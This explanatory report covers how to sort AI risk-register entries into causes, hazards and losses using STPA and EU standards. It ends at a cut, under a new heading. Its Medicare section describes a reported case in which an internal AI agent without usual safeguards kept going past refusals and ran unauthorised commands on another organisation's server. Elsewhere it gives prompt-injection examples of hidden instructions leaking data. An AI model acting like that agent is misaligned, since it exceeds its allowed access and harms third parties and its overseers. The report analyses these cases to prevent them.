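Researchers disagree about whether losing control of an AI is itself a harm. Barrett and colleagues report Francesca Gomez's view that it is, whatever follows. They also describe a more common view, that it leads to a hazardous state. If people's well-being depends on a system that nobody controls, the system is in a dangerous condition even while it is working well.

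The second view fits Carlucci and colleagues' definition better. "Staff cannot stop or reverse the agent's changes in time" is a state of the company, leads to losses in a bad enough environment, and is something to prevent. Reversing the statement also gives a constraint that a company can test, for example by timing how long staff take to stop the agent and restore an earlier version of the code.

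Listing loss of control as a loss also puts the same condition on both the hazard list and the loss list. Their eighth hazard, which they link to this loss, is that the way the company has deployed the AI prevents "safe rollback or shutdown". Being unable to undo the AI's changes or shut it down is a large part of what they mean by losing control.

If stakeholders value control for its own sake, the analyst can keep both entries by defining the hazard as temporary and the loss as permanent. A company that spends an hour unable to stop its agent is in a hazardous state but may come to no harm, whereas permanently losing control of its software is a loss even if the software still works. Some researchers reserve "loss of control" for the permanent kind, while others use it for temporary deviations from intended behaviour, so an entry with only that phrase is ambiguous.

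### Losses for the developer and losses for everyone else

Carlucci and colleagues list six losses in their analysis: loss of control, lost intellectual property, breaches of the company's ethical standards or safety policies, lost reputation, lost revenue, and lost regulatory compliance or legal standing. None is a death or an injury. They chose these losses from the viewpoint of the developer and its executives, and they acknowledge that this appears to understate the stakes.

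Carlucci and colleagues treat society as a separate, higher-level stakeholder with a larger system of its own. If someone steals a model, the developer loses intellectual property, while for society the theft may mean that a dangerous technology spreads out of control and that injuries may follow much later. They argue that mixing the two levels would blur the boundary and make the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements that anyone could act on.

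They are right to keep the levels apart. The stolen model is a loss on the developer's list and a cause or a hazard on society's, and including it as both in a single list would be confusing. But the developer's list can still include public harm. In STPA, losses can happen outside the system boundary, like the deaths near Leveson's chemical plant. If the plant's owners listed only lost revenue and reputation, a release that nobody could trace to them might not count as a hazard.

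An AI developer can make the same correction without widening the boundary. It could add "death or injury to members of the public" to its losses and link that loss to the hazards that might contribute to it. It could leave governments to examine how society should respond in their own analyses.

### One wrong diagnosis in two different columns

Health care has more experience with hazard lists than most industries that use AI. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies STPA to software that suggests diagnoses from medical data, such as images. It focuses on how clinicians work with the software and excludes data quality and algorithm faults.

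| Losses | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Harm to the patient | The clinician relies too heavily on the software |
| Delayed or incorrect treatment decisions | The clinician is biased against the software's advice |
| The clinician loses trust in the software | The software's explanations are inconsistent or unclear |
| Inaccurate or unreliable diagnoses | Communication between clinician and software breaks down |
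| | The clinician's understanding doesn't match the software's output |

The losses column contains a causal chain. An inaccurate diagnosis can lead to the wrong treatment, which can harm the patient. But the patient may escape harm, for example because a second doctor catches the mistake, so the inaccurate diagnosis and the wrong treatment decision are better classified as hazards under the strict definition. Most of the listed hazards then become causes, like the Handbook's "operator is distracted".

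Lost trust is a strange loss to list here. A clinician who stops trusting unreliable software protects her patients. If the software is reliable, her lost trust may make her ignore good advice, so a loss would be causing the second hazard on the list.

The first two hazards also translate poorly into constraints. Inverting them gives the requirements that the clinician must not rely too heavily on the software and must not be biased against it. These don't specify how much reliance is right, and the designers cannot enforce them. "A clinician must not issue a diagnosis that contradicts the available evidence" would give the designers a clearer target, and over-reliance and bias would remain on the list of causes to investigate.

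Both teams used STPA, but Rismani and colleagues listed "clinician misdiagnoses the patient" as a hazard, while Hagiwara and colleagues listed inaccurate diagnoses as a loss. Carlucci and colleagues expect such differences. They write that other analysts working from the same sources would plausibly produce other hazard lists, and that this is normal for methods that rely on judgement. STPA makes these judgements visible so that others can challenge them, which is useful only if someone does. Some classifications can still be better than others, even when the difference comes from analysts' judgement.

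A badly sorted list can still lead to useful design work. Hagiwara and colleagues used their analysis to derive six guidelines and build a prototype that shows clinicians how confident the software is and whether different methods of explaining its output agree. They tested the agreement score on 40 images of skin lesions. For one pair of methods, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the result, agreement averaged only 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hagiwara and colleagues treat 0.4 or less as a warning sign. Given the average and spread they report, at least four in five images would trigger that warning, so it would do little to single out the dangerous cases. The test involved no patients and no clinicians making decisions, so it can't show whether the guidelines reduce wrong diagnoses. A study with users is still to come.

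### Hazard logs in the health service

Britain's National Health Service has standards that make hazard logs routine. According to *AI Safety in Dentistry*, a website for dental professionals, DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy it. A manufacturer must appoint a registered clinician who is responsible for the product's safety case. The manufacturer's hazard log lists every way the software could plausibly contribute to patient harm, and the team scores each hazard's likelihood and severity before and after mitigation.

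The description "every way the software could contribute to harm" covers causes as well as hazards. A team following it could log "speech recognition error" next to "wrong dose in the patient's record". The scores before and after would then be hard to interpret, because fixing the speech recognition would lower the likelihood of both entries.

The division between manufacturer and deploying organisation does match how hazards change with the system boundary. Some hospitals use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical notes. Suppose a patient mentions a penicillin allergy and the scribe leaves it out. For the manufacturer, the hazard is that the software omits a mentioned allergy from the note. For the hospital, that omission is a cause, and the hazard is that a doctor prescribes from a record that lacks a known allergy. The hospital can add safeguards that the manufacturer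 can't, such as asking the patient about allergies again before anyone gives the drug. An allergic reaction is a loss in both hazard logs.

*The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* announces an investigation into AI scribes by HSSIB, England's health safety investigator. If investigators find that a scribe contributed to harm, they could check whether the manufacturer's and the hospital's hazard logs had already included the hazard, and whether the safeguards listed against it were working. Checking many incidents this way would begin to test whether hazard logs prevent losses, which a case study of a single analysis cannot do.

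## How consistently people and models tell the types apart

No published study appears to have measured how often people or language models assign the wrong type to entries in an AI hazard list, though two STPA teams did classify a wrong diagnosis as different types. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on hazard analysis, tools that use language models to write the analysis, and studies that sort real AI incidents into failures and harms.

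### Agreement beyond chance

A direct test would be simple to run. Several people would get the same entries, definitions and system boundary, and each would label every entry as a cause, a hazard or a loss without consulting the others. Suppose two analysts do this for 100 entries and agree on 70. Some of that agreement is luck. If each of them labels 50 entries as causes, 30 as hazards and 20 as losses, random labelling in those proportions would still produce agreement on about 38:

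0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

Researchers often correct for luck with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Here it is:

(0.70 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.52

The analysts' agreement is only about halfway between chance and perfect. How much this matters depends partly on which types they confused. If they mostly disagreed about causes and hazards, they may have drawn the boundary differently, and a clearer one might fix this. Disagreement about whether a patient's injury is a hazard would be harder to excuse under any of the definitions.

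People could agree perfectly on the labels and still be wrong. For example, two engineers trained to start from component failures might both mislabel "brake failure" as a hazard. The test would therefore need an answer key, and whoever wrote the key would have to justify it using a stated definition.

Researchers have run hazard analysis experiments with small groups of students, but to compare how well techniques help people find safety requirements or hazards, rather than to test how consistently people tell the types apart. Counting hazards can reward people for mislabeling causes and failure modes as hazards. Suppose two groups analyse the airliner that slows down too little after landing. One group lists that single hazard, while the other lists "brake failure", "hydraulic leak" and "wet runway". The second group has no system-level hazard, but its three entries will make it look more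 thorough unless the markers check the types before they count.

### Language models that write hazard analyses

Language models can now draft most of an STPA analysis, and they produce a lot for people to check. In the tests in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), models from five vendors wrote between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that language models completed STPA tasks with high accuracy. They tested their software on real STPA models built by engineers and researchers. High accuracy on such material doesn't guarantee that causes, hazards and losses are labeled correctly, because published STPA analyses often list causes or losses as hazards. A language model that matched those entries would repeat the experts'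 mistakes.

Tetteh and colleagues built a tool that controls some steps of the analysis more tightly than others. A language model writes the losses, hazards and control structure with no set list of items to fill in. The program then creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply.

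The tool runs eight automatic checks on the finished analysis for vague language, passive voice, overconfidence, unverified standards, missing confidence levels, missing limitations, leaks of sensitive data and incomplete links between entries. If a check finds an error, the tool won't produce a PDF or email the report unless an engineer gives a written reason for overriding the block. None of the checks tests whether an entry has the right type. "Brake failure" is neither vague nor overconfident, so it could pass the checks as a hazard if the model linked it to a loss.

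The tool can also compare different models' analyses of the same system. An early version matched entries by their identifiers, and it reported 100% disagreement between two models only because they had given the same controllers different names. The current version removes common words such as "the", then divides the number of words two entries share by the total number of distinct words across the two. It matches the highest-scoring pairs above 0.4.

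Suppose one model's hazard list includes "The assistant presents an excessive dose as safe". The table compares this entry with two invented entries from a second model's list.

| Second model's entry | Actual type | Shared words | Score | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model in the assistant invents an excessive dose | Cause | 3 of 7 | 0.43 | Yes |
| The software tells users that dangerous amounts are safe | Hazard | 1 of 10 | 0.10 | No |

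The tool would match the hazard with one of its causes and miss a paraphrase of the hazard itself. Tetteh and colleagues know about the missed paraphrases, and when they compared entries by meaning instead, the match rates for losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints rose by 43 to 61 percentage points. Comparing by meaning probably wouldn't stop the tool from matching a hazard with its cause, because inventing an excessive dose and presenting one are also close in meaning.

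The tool compares losses only with losses and hazards only with hazards. If one model lists a wrong diagnosis as a hazard and another lists it as a loss, both entries remain unmatched, as if each model had missed something. If the tool matched entries across all the columns and counted the pairs whose labels differ, it would measure how often models label the same item differently.

Tetteh and colleagues report one kappa, 0.39, for agreement between a language model judge and a scanner that searches the text for fixed patterns. They treat the judge only as a cross-check. The result is a warning against having one language model grade another's hazard list without human checks, although the comparison didn't concern hazard types.

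They also applied STPA to their own kind of tool. They went through the four types of unsafe control action and reported hazards that include an unlogged call to the language model, a report emailed while errors remain, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. By the Handbook's criteria, the tampered description is a cause and the unlogged call is a missing safeguard. The emailed report is closer to a hazard, although the danger depends on which errors remain. A clearer hazard would be "the tool gives engineers an analysis that omits a serious hazard". All three conditions could contribute to that hazard or make it harder to detect.

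Written instructions might help models tell the types apart. Tetteh and colleagues gave a model 21 principles for safety analysis, such as not inventing standards and writing measurable constraints. On 20 adversarial test cases, its mean safety score rose from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no such difference. A developer could add the Handbook's three criteria for a hazard to the principles and test the effect in the same way.

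Such a test would need repeated runs, because a model that sorts a list correctly once may not do so again. In an early experiment, Tetteh and colleagues saw a jump in how many of their principles the output covered, but the jump disappeared when they repeated the experiment with settings that removed randomness.

### What 499 incidents had in common

People also sort real incidents, and they usually know the outcome before the cause. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 publicly reported generative AI incidents. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, two public collections that people review by hand.

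For each incident, they recorded up to two harms, up to two groups of people harmed, and every failure mode that applied. They use "failure mode" more broadly than engineers do, to include what users do with a system as well as faults inside it. The table shows five of the fourteen failure modes, and one incident can appear in several rows.

| Failure mode | Incidents | Share of the 499 |
|---|---|---|
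| Malicious use | 198 | 40% |
| Problems with collecting and using data | 86 | 17% |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | 80 | 16% |
| Hallucination | 56 | 11% |
| Weak resistance to adversarial prompts | 19 | 4% |

Li and colleagues thus treat hallucination, and the weakness that jailbreaks exploit, as contributors to harm rather than as harms. Together, the two apply to at most 75 incidents, or 15%. A risk register built around jailbreaks and hallucinations would omit most of the reported failures.

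In 301 incidents (60%), at least one failure was in how someone used the system. The harm mostly fell on people who weren't using it. The most common category, with 178 incidents, was harm to autonomy, which includes impersonation and the loss of rights over one's work or likeness. In all but one, the victims were individuals or organisations other than the user. Hallucination was the most common failure when the harm fell on users or the companies that supplied the system.

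These shares describe only public reports. Li and colleagues warn that sensational events such as deepfakes may be over-reported, while companies have little reason to publish faults they find during development. Li and colleagues also say that readers usually can't establish from the reports whether a failure caused the harm.

The coding scheme has no column for hazards. For a scam that uses a fake video of a company executive, it records malicious use and a financial loss. It leaves out the hazard that connects them, which is that a video generator produces a convincing imitation of a real person without that person's consent. A developer can address that hazard but can't control whether people attempt fraud.

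Some of the 41 entries in the list of harms also belong to other types under the strict definition. "Toxic content", with 48 incidents, is something the system produces, so it is usually a hazard. "Over-reliance" is a cause. Cyberattacks are events that may or may not end in a loss. Separating failures from harms removes the most obvious confusion, but without a column for hazards between them, the coders had to list system outputs as either failures or harms.

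The harm column also mixes actual and possible losses. When a report didn't establish whether anyone had come to harm, Li and colleagues coded the worst case. In one incident, a chatbot convinced a user to have her dog put down, and the coders assumed that the decision was wrong and that she suffered significant harm. Analysts using STPA also assume a worst case, but to decide whether a condition is a hazard, not to record a loss. The OECD would class a case like this as a hazard, not an incident.

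They handled false court filings better. When a lawyer filed a document citing cases that a chatbot had invented, they coded both hallucination and improper use, because they judged that the harm required both the chatbot's false cases and the lawyer's failure to check them. A law firm could list "the firm files a document that cites non-existent cases" as the hazard and link both causes to it. Checking every citation before filing would prevent the hazard even if the chatbot continued to invent cases.

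### How far the coders agreed

Two of the researchers coded the 499 incidents. They trained together on a random 10%, coded the rest independently, and met periodically to discuss every disagreement until they reached consensus. They published the final codes but no agreement rate, so readers can't tell how often they disagreed at first. Another pair using the same method might settle on different labels.

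Velázquez and colleagues analysed 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds and found that most harm fell on the person using the system and was not malicious. Li and colleagues found roughly the opposite, and they attribute the difference to generative AI. They may well be right, since other researchers also found that speech generators mostly harmed people other than their users. But some of the difference may come from how the incidents were classified, because Velázquez and colleagues used language models while Li and colleagues did it by hand. Applying both methods to the same incidents would help check this.

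Coding causes is harder still because outsiders rarely have the technical details. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor propose that coders mark each label as "known" or "potential". When expert annotators tried the scheme on about the first 12% of the AI Incident Database, roughly half of their labels were "potential", meaning they were informed guesses.

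In one example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The annotators inferred two technical causes, limited training data and a bias in the data's distribution. The hazard, that the service presented a harmless post as a threat, is easier to establish from the reports. The police acted on the translation without knowing it was wrong, and the loss was the wrongful arrest. An analyst can therefore be nearly certain about the hazard and the loss while still guessing at the cause.

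Pittaras and McGregor treat disagreement between annotators as information, because it can show that an incident is opaque or hard to diagnose. This is a sensible way to handle uncertain causes, but annotators may also disagree about types because they used different definitions or drew different boundaries. If a database records only the final label, readers can't tell these reasons from a lack of evidence.

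### Typing the Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body.

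OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. According to the email, the model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted any data.

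The table sorts the main facts with the boundary drawn around OpenAI's operation, meaning the agent, its tools, the monitoring and the staff.

| Fact | Type | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider obtained non-public government files | Loss, if the stakeholders count any breach of confidentiality | OpenAI and the government both report it |
| The agent carries out unauthorised operations on another organisation's server | Hazard | OpenAI accepts that the access was unauthorised |
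| The agent ran without the usual safeguards | Cause | Reported |
| The agent continued after the portal refused its requests | Cause | The prime minister described repeated refusals, but the agent's reasons are hard to establish from outside |
| The portal accepted instructions from someone without an account | Environment, and also a contributing cause | Services Australia confirmed a vulnerability, but its exact role is disputed |
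| OpenAI took 83 days to notify the agency | Weakness in a safeguard that limits the loss | The dates are public |

The types change from Services Australia's side. The agent becomes part of the environment because the agency can't control it. The agency's hazard is that its portal lets an outsider without an account run instructions and read non-public files. The software fault is a cause of that hazard, and the loss of confidential files is the same for both organisations.

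Coders using Li and colleagues' scheme would have trouble choosing a failure mode. Nobody used the agent maliciously, and it didn't enter the portal because of a hallucination. "Failure of safety guardrails" comes closest, but this agent lacked the usual guardrails. None of the fourteen failure modes describes an agent that goes beyond its task, which is understandable for a list drawn from earlier incidents, but coders can describe the hazard without such a category.

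Sources differ even on the date, with the AI Incident Database's *government of australia* page giving 18 June and Information Age giving 19 June. Both can be correct, since it was still 18 June in California when the agent got in.

The Australian government had a similar problem with categories. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the government had designed and tested its incident processes for malicious cyber activity. Those processes did not suit a novel event of this kind, and uncertainty about how novel it was delayed consideration of the wider implications. A category based on the state of the system, such as "an outsider can run instructions on a government server", would have covered the breach whether a criminal or a research agent was responsible. The review uses "hazard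 types" differently, to mean kinds of emergency such as cyber incidents.

The review called OpenAI's initial disclosure inadequate and judged the immediate cyber impact less significant than what the incident revealed about Australia's preparedness. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access, which occurred during internal training and evaluation, and its handling of the response. An analyst should therefore record the breach and the slow notification separately, because better limits on the agent might have prevented the breach, but only faster detection and reporting could have fixed the slow notification.

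The most disputed fact is how the agent got in. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported in late September that the website's archived code had directed visitors to an address that required no login. The agent might have followed the site's directions instead of working around a block. At that point, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs. According to OpenAI's email, which became public later, the agent made the server carry out instructions, which goes beyond opening an unprotected page. But the email also says no account or password was needed, so a badly configured portal could still have been one of the causes.

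If the hazard column listed "hack", whether that entry belonged there would depend on how this dispute was resolved. "The agent carries out unauthorised operations on another organisation's server" fits both accounts. The logs could show which causes to fix, but OpenAI can list the hazard without waiting for an agreed explanation.

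## How to rewrite a mixed AI risk list as a typed hazard list

Rewriting a mixed list involves relabeling each entry, placing it in the column for its type, and linking it to entries in the other columns. Two existing formats, a draft European standard on AI risk management and a pair of machine-readable vocabularies, have a separate place for each type.

### Four headings in a draft European standard

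CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's standards bodies, are developing prEN 18228 for organisations that provide AI systems, to support the EU's AI Act. According to the preview in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, the draft defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", like ISO/IEC Guide 51 and unlike STPA. A hazardous situation is also exposure to a hazard, as in Guide 51, but harm means damage to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights.

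An annex gives examples of hazards with their "risk scenarios", hazardous situations and harms. A risk scenario seems to take the place of ISO 14971's sequence of events. The table breaks down an invented email leak according to that reading.

| Heading | Email leak |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The assistant can attach a user's medical letters to any email |
| Risk scenario | A web page contains hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them and emails a letter to a stranger |
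| Hazardous situation | The letter is in the stranger's inbox |
| Harm | The stranger reads the letter |

Under the draft, interference with a right is harm even if the person loses nothing, so reading someone's letter can count as harm. One of the notes gives the example of someone accessing personal information without consent. An analyst can therefore record a harm without waiting for fraud or blackmail.

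The definition also counts damage to property only if it can affect people's health or rights. The draft is not intended for managing organisations' own risks, so a company following it would have no reason to list damage to its own reputation.

An attack can fit under more than one of the four headings. According to the notes on "hazard", cyber threats can both cause hazards and be hazards, so prompt injection, such as the hidden instructions in the email leak, could go under either "hazard" or "risk scenario". The same committee's draft on logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, cites the same definition with a stricter note, under which threats and vulnerabilities are hazards only if they are themselves a source of harm. Hidden text harms nobody unless the assistant follows it, so under the stricter note prompt injection fits better under "risk scenario".

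The logging draft also gives providers a practical reason to get the types right, because they have to examine each hazardous situation to decide which logging requirements apply. If the harm would be irreversible, for example, they must keep logs at least until someone can identify the harm. A provider that lists only "prompt injection" can't tell whether the harm would be irreversible, because that depends on what the assistant does next.

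The draft's wording may still change. The European trade union confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2026) reports that the committee finalised its draft in December 2025. The public enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments, began in May 2026. Germany's comment period ended on 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). iTeh Standards gives 30 March 2027 as the expected publication date.

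Even after the risk management standard is published, companies that follow it can presume that they meet the matching legal requirements only once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the European Commission announced such a citation in October 2026 for a different AI standard, on quality management. The draft risk management standard has not yet been cited.

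### Linked classes in AIRO and VAIR

*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes two ontologies, which are vocabularies that group terms into classes and connect them with named relations so that software can search and combine entries. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) has 56 classes and 61 relations. The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) has 402 terms that are more specific, including 44 risk sources, 4 consequences, 5 impacts and 20 risk controls.

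AIRO takes many of its terms from ISO's general risk vocabulary, including "risk source", which covers both hazards and threats. A consequence is the direct outcome of a risk, and an impact is its effect on people, society or the environment. Golpayegani and colleagues separate the two because ISO's risk documents focus on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act focuses on people's health, safety and rights.

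One of the paper's cases is VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates how likely a victim of gender violence is to be assaulted again by the same person. The police use its score to decide whether to protect her. The table applies AIRO's classes to the paper's account of the case and compares them with STPA's types, with the police inside the system boundary.

| AIRO class | VioGén | STPA type |
|---|---|---|
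| Risk source | The questionnaire is ambiguous, or the victim answers it at a bad time | Cause |
| Risk source | Officers trust the score despite warning signs | Cause |
| Risk | The score may understate the danger | Cause |
| Consequence | The police leave a person in danger without protection | Hazard |
| Impact | The perpetrator assaults her again | Loss |
| Risk control | Officers may raise the score | Safeguard |

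In AIRO, a hazard is a type of risk source, near the start of the chain, while the STPA hazard here corresponds to AIRO's consequence.

The links between entries matter as much as their classes. Golpayegani and colleagues print some of the code describing Proctify, a fictional tool that monitors students during online exams. One line links the tool to the risk that it is inaccurate for people with darker skin, and another links it to a control, bias testing. Neither line records that the testing is meant to reduce that risk. A reader can guess the connection when there is one risk and one control, but not when there are twenty of each.

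AIRO doesn't fully prevent mixing either. An automated checker flagged some of its classes as not mutually exclusive, and Golpayegani and colleagues kept them that way because one item can belong to more than one class. So the software may accept "data breach" as both a risk source and a consequence, and a person still has to decide what the entry means.

Golpayegani and colleagues analysed 63 studies that cite the AIRO vocabulary and found that 22 had reused it. IBM's research division has also built on it. A shared vocabulary is most useful when several organisations exchange entries or a regulator wants to search them, but a spreadsheet is enough for one product.

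### Sorting ten entries

Suppose a company offers a general-purpose assistant that can read and send email, search a user's files, browse the web and make payments. People use it for anything from answering tax questions to shortlisting job applicants. The company's risk register has ten entries under the heading "Hazards": prompt injection, biased training data, hallucination, data breach, bioweapon attack, over-reliance, no human review, reputational damage, excessive permissions and model drift.

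Before sorting the entries, the company has to declare the system's boundary. The system, called "the assistant" below, includes the model, filters, tools, stored conversations, interface and operating staff, but not the users.

The company also has to agree on its losses. It settles on five:

- **L1:** Someone dies or is injured.
- **L2:** Someone learns private information that they have no right to know.
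- **L3:** A user loses money or data.
- **L4:** Someone unfairly misses out on a job, a loan or a service.
- **L5:** The company's reputation suffers.

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to write down any losses they deliberately exclude. This company excludes environmental damage caused by its electricity use and tracks that damage elsewhere.

The analyst then asks four questions about each entry, in order, and stops at the first "yes":

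1. Is it an outcome that stakeholders reject in itself? If so, it is a loss.
2. Is it a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in some worst-case environment, and that the designers must prevent? If so, it is a hazard.
3. Does it produce such a state, alone or together with other things? If so, it is a cause.
4. Is it the absence of something that would prevent the state or limit the loss? If so, it is a missing safeguard. That is also a cause, but it deserves a mark of its own because the repair is to add what is missing.

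An entry that gets four "no" answers may describe the environment, or it may be too vague to sort.

| Entry | Reason | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Hidden instructions can make the assistant leak data, but it may also ignore them | Cause |
| Biased training data | It affects nobody until the assistant acts on what the model learned | Cause |
| Hallucination | The model invents something, which may or may not matter | Cause (failure mode) |
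| Data breach | Someone has seen information they had no right to see | Loss (L2) |
| Bioweapon attack | The deaths are the loss, and the attack happens in the environment | Loss (L1) |
| Over-reliance | The users who fail to check answers are outside the boundary | Environment |
| No human review | The absence of a check produces nothing by itself | Missing safeguard |
| Reputational damage | The company wants to avoid it for its own sake | Loss (L5) |
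| Excessive permissions | They do nothing until the assistant uses them | Cause |
| Model drift | The model becomes less reliable or behaves differently over time | Cause |

The company listed all ten entries as hazards, but three are losses, six are causes (counting the missing safeguard), and one describes the environment. If the company only moved them into the right columns, the hazard column would be empty.

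### Writing the missing hazards

If an entry is a cause, the analyst asks what the assistant might do as a result. For example, a model that has learned from biased hiring decisions might rank a woman below an equally qualified man. If the entry is a loss, the analyst asks how the assistant could contribute to it. For a bioweapon attack, the hazard is that the assistant helps someone make the weapon. In both cases, the analyst looks for the last state that the company can still prevent.

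A vague entry may need splitting first. "Model drift" could mean that the model's knowledge is out of date because the world has changed, or that an update has changed the model's behaviour. The company would deal with the first by refreshing its sources and with the second by repeating its tests after every update.

In the finished table, each hazard has its own row. Each cause is a specific version of an entry from the old register, with the old name in brackets.

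| Hazard | Losses | Causes | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H1.** The assistant discloses personal data to someone not entitled to it | L2 | Hidden instructions request files (prompt injection). The assistant can open files its task does not need (excessive permissions). Nobody checks outgoing attachments (no human review). | Compare the recipient with an access list before sending |
| **H2.** The assistant spends money, deletes files or sends messages without the user's authority | L3 | Hidden instructions order a payment (prompt injection). The assistant can delete files when it only needs to read them (excessive permissions). The model invents an approval (hallucination). Nobody approves large payments (no human review). | Cap payments and delay permanent deletion |
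| **H3.** The assistant presents false medical, legal or financial information as fact | L1, L3 | The model invents a dose or a tax rule (hallucination). Its knowledge is out of date (model drift). | Take doses, laws and rates from a maintained source |
| **H4.** The assistant gives an unauthorised user substantial help in making a biological weapon | L1 | An update weakens the model's refusals (model drift). Nobody looks into accounts that repeatedly make forbidden requests (no human review). | Screen answers about dangerous biology |
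| **H5.** The assistant ranks equally qualified people differently because of their sex or ethnic origin | L4 | The model learned from biased hiring decisions (biased training data). | Hide details that reveal sex or ethnic origin |
| **H6.** The assistant encourages a user to harm themselves | L1 | An update makes the model agree with users too readily (model drift). | Direct the user to crisis support |

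The table does not link any hazard to L5 because all six could damage the company's reputation, so the links would not help anyone choose between the hazards.

H1 and L2 are closely related, but H1 can occur without L2. If an email goes to the wrong address and the company recalls it before anyone opens it, the hazard has occurred, but nobody has learned anything private.

Nothing in the old register pointed to H6, which came from asking what else the assistant could do to contribute to a death. Its row lists only one cause because the search for its causes has barely begun. H2's row lists four, mainly because the old register concentrated on security. The number of causes in a row therefore reflects where people have looked and is a poor guide to how dangerous the hazard is.

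The table has 13 links between causes and hazards, although the old register supplied only six causes. "No human review" appears under three hazards, where it means that nobody checks attachments, approves payments or looks into suspicious accounts, respectively. Someone who had staff approve payments might have marked the old entry as finished while the other two checks were still missing. Galdon Clavell and colleagues similarly separate risks from mechanisms so that each route to a harm gets its own test.

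When the company adds one of these checks, the entry moves from the causes column to the safeguards column. The entry should stay on the list because the check may fail later or someone may remove it to save time.

The links to losses also help set priorities. Leveson and Thomas note that stakeholders can rank their losses, and that the ranking then applies to everything linked to them. If this company ranks death and injury first, H3, H4 and H6 move to the top. That ranking covers only severity, so the company still has to estimate how often each hazard occurs. A weekly leak may deserve attention before a much worse but extremely unlikely event.

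### Turning two hazards into constraints

Inverting H1 gives two constraints, one for prevention and one for when prevention fails:

- The assistant must not disclose personal data to anyone not entitled to it.
- If it does, the company must detect the disclosure, cut off access where it still can, and tell the people affected.

To test the first constraint, the company could fill a dummy account with invented medical records and watch for them in outgoing messages. Some tests would use hidden instructions, while others would need no attacker, such as asking the assistant to email "Anna" when the user has two contacts called Anna. Mixing up recipients was not on the old register, but it still violates the constraint.

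Someone also has to decide who is "entitled" to which information, which the old entry, "data breach", did not require. For example, a manager may be allowed to know that an employee is on sick leave but not what the illness is.

H2 can be inverted in the same way:

- The assistant must not spend money, delete files or send messages without the user's authority.
- If it does, the company must be able to stop it and, where possible, reverse what it did.

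The difficult word here is "authority". If a user writes "book me a hotel in Leeds", has she authorised a non-refundable £400 room? The company could set a spending limit, ask before every payment, or let users choose. The constraint is deliberately worded to allow any of these options.

The constraints can also conflict. If a user says he is about to kill himself, the second constraint for H6 might require staff to contact the emergency services. That would disclose sensitive personal data, which the first constraint for H1 restricts. The company could resolve the conflict by treating emergency services as entitled to the information when a life is in danger. Its lawyers would need to check this, which they can do before an emergency occurs.

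### Where judgement remains

Over-reliance is part of the environment in this list only because the users are outside the boundary. Suppose an accountancy firm gives the assistant to its staff and draws a boundary that includes them. The firm's hazard might then be filing a tax return with false figures, with over-reliance as one of the causes. Unlike the assistant's developer, the firm can require staff to check the figures.

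VioGén resembles the accountancy firm in that the officers who use its score are part of the protection system. Their power to raise the score was meant as a safeguard, but according to an audit that Golpayegani and colleagues cite, officers trusted the score in most cases. A list that puts users outside the system boundary could record this power as a safeguard without showing why it often failed.

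The assistant's developer should not ignore over-reliance either, because the developer controls the interface, which may present a guess in the same way as a fact from an official source. "The interface does not distinguish guesses from checked facts" is inside the boundary and could be added as a cause of H3. The list would then include the part of the problem that the developer can fix, while users' habits would stay in the environment.

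Whether excessive permissions are a cause or a hazard depends on where the system boundary is drawn. Carlucci and colleagues list them as a hazard, while the table above treats them as a cause. Suppose a separate team runs only the software that grants permissions. The assistant is then part of the environment of that team's system, and in the worst case it tries everything it is able to do. "The software grants the assistant permissions that its task does not require" meets all three criteria for a hazard, because it is a state of the team's whole system, it leads to a loss in the worst case, and the team can prevent it. In the company's own table, however, listing excessive permissions beside H1 would double-count any leak that involved them.

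The European draft would classify other entries differently. Reputational damage would come off the list, because the draft covers harm to people. Prompt injection could become a hazard under the risk management draft's notes. A company that needs both an STPA list and documents for the AI Act could keep one set of facts and add a column for the European heading, without having to decide which meaning of "hazard" is correct.

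### Costs, and when a plain list is enough

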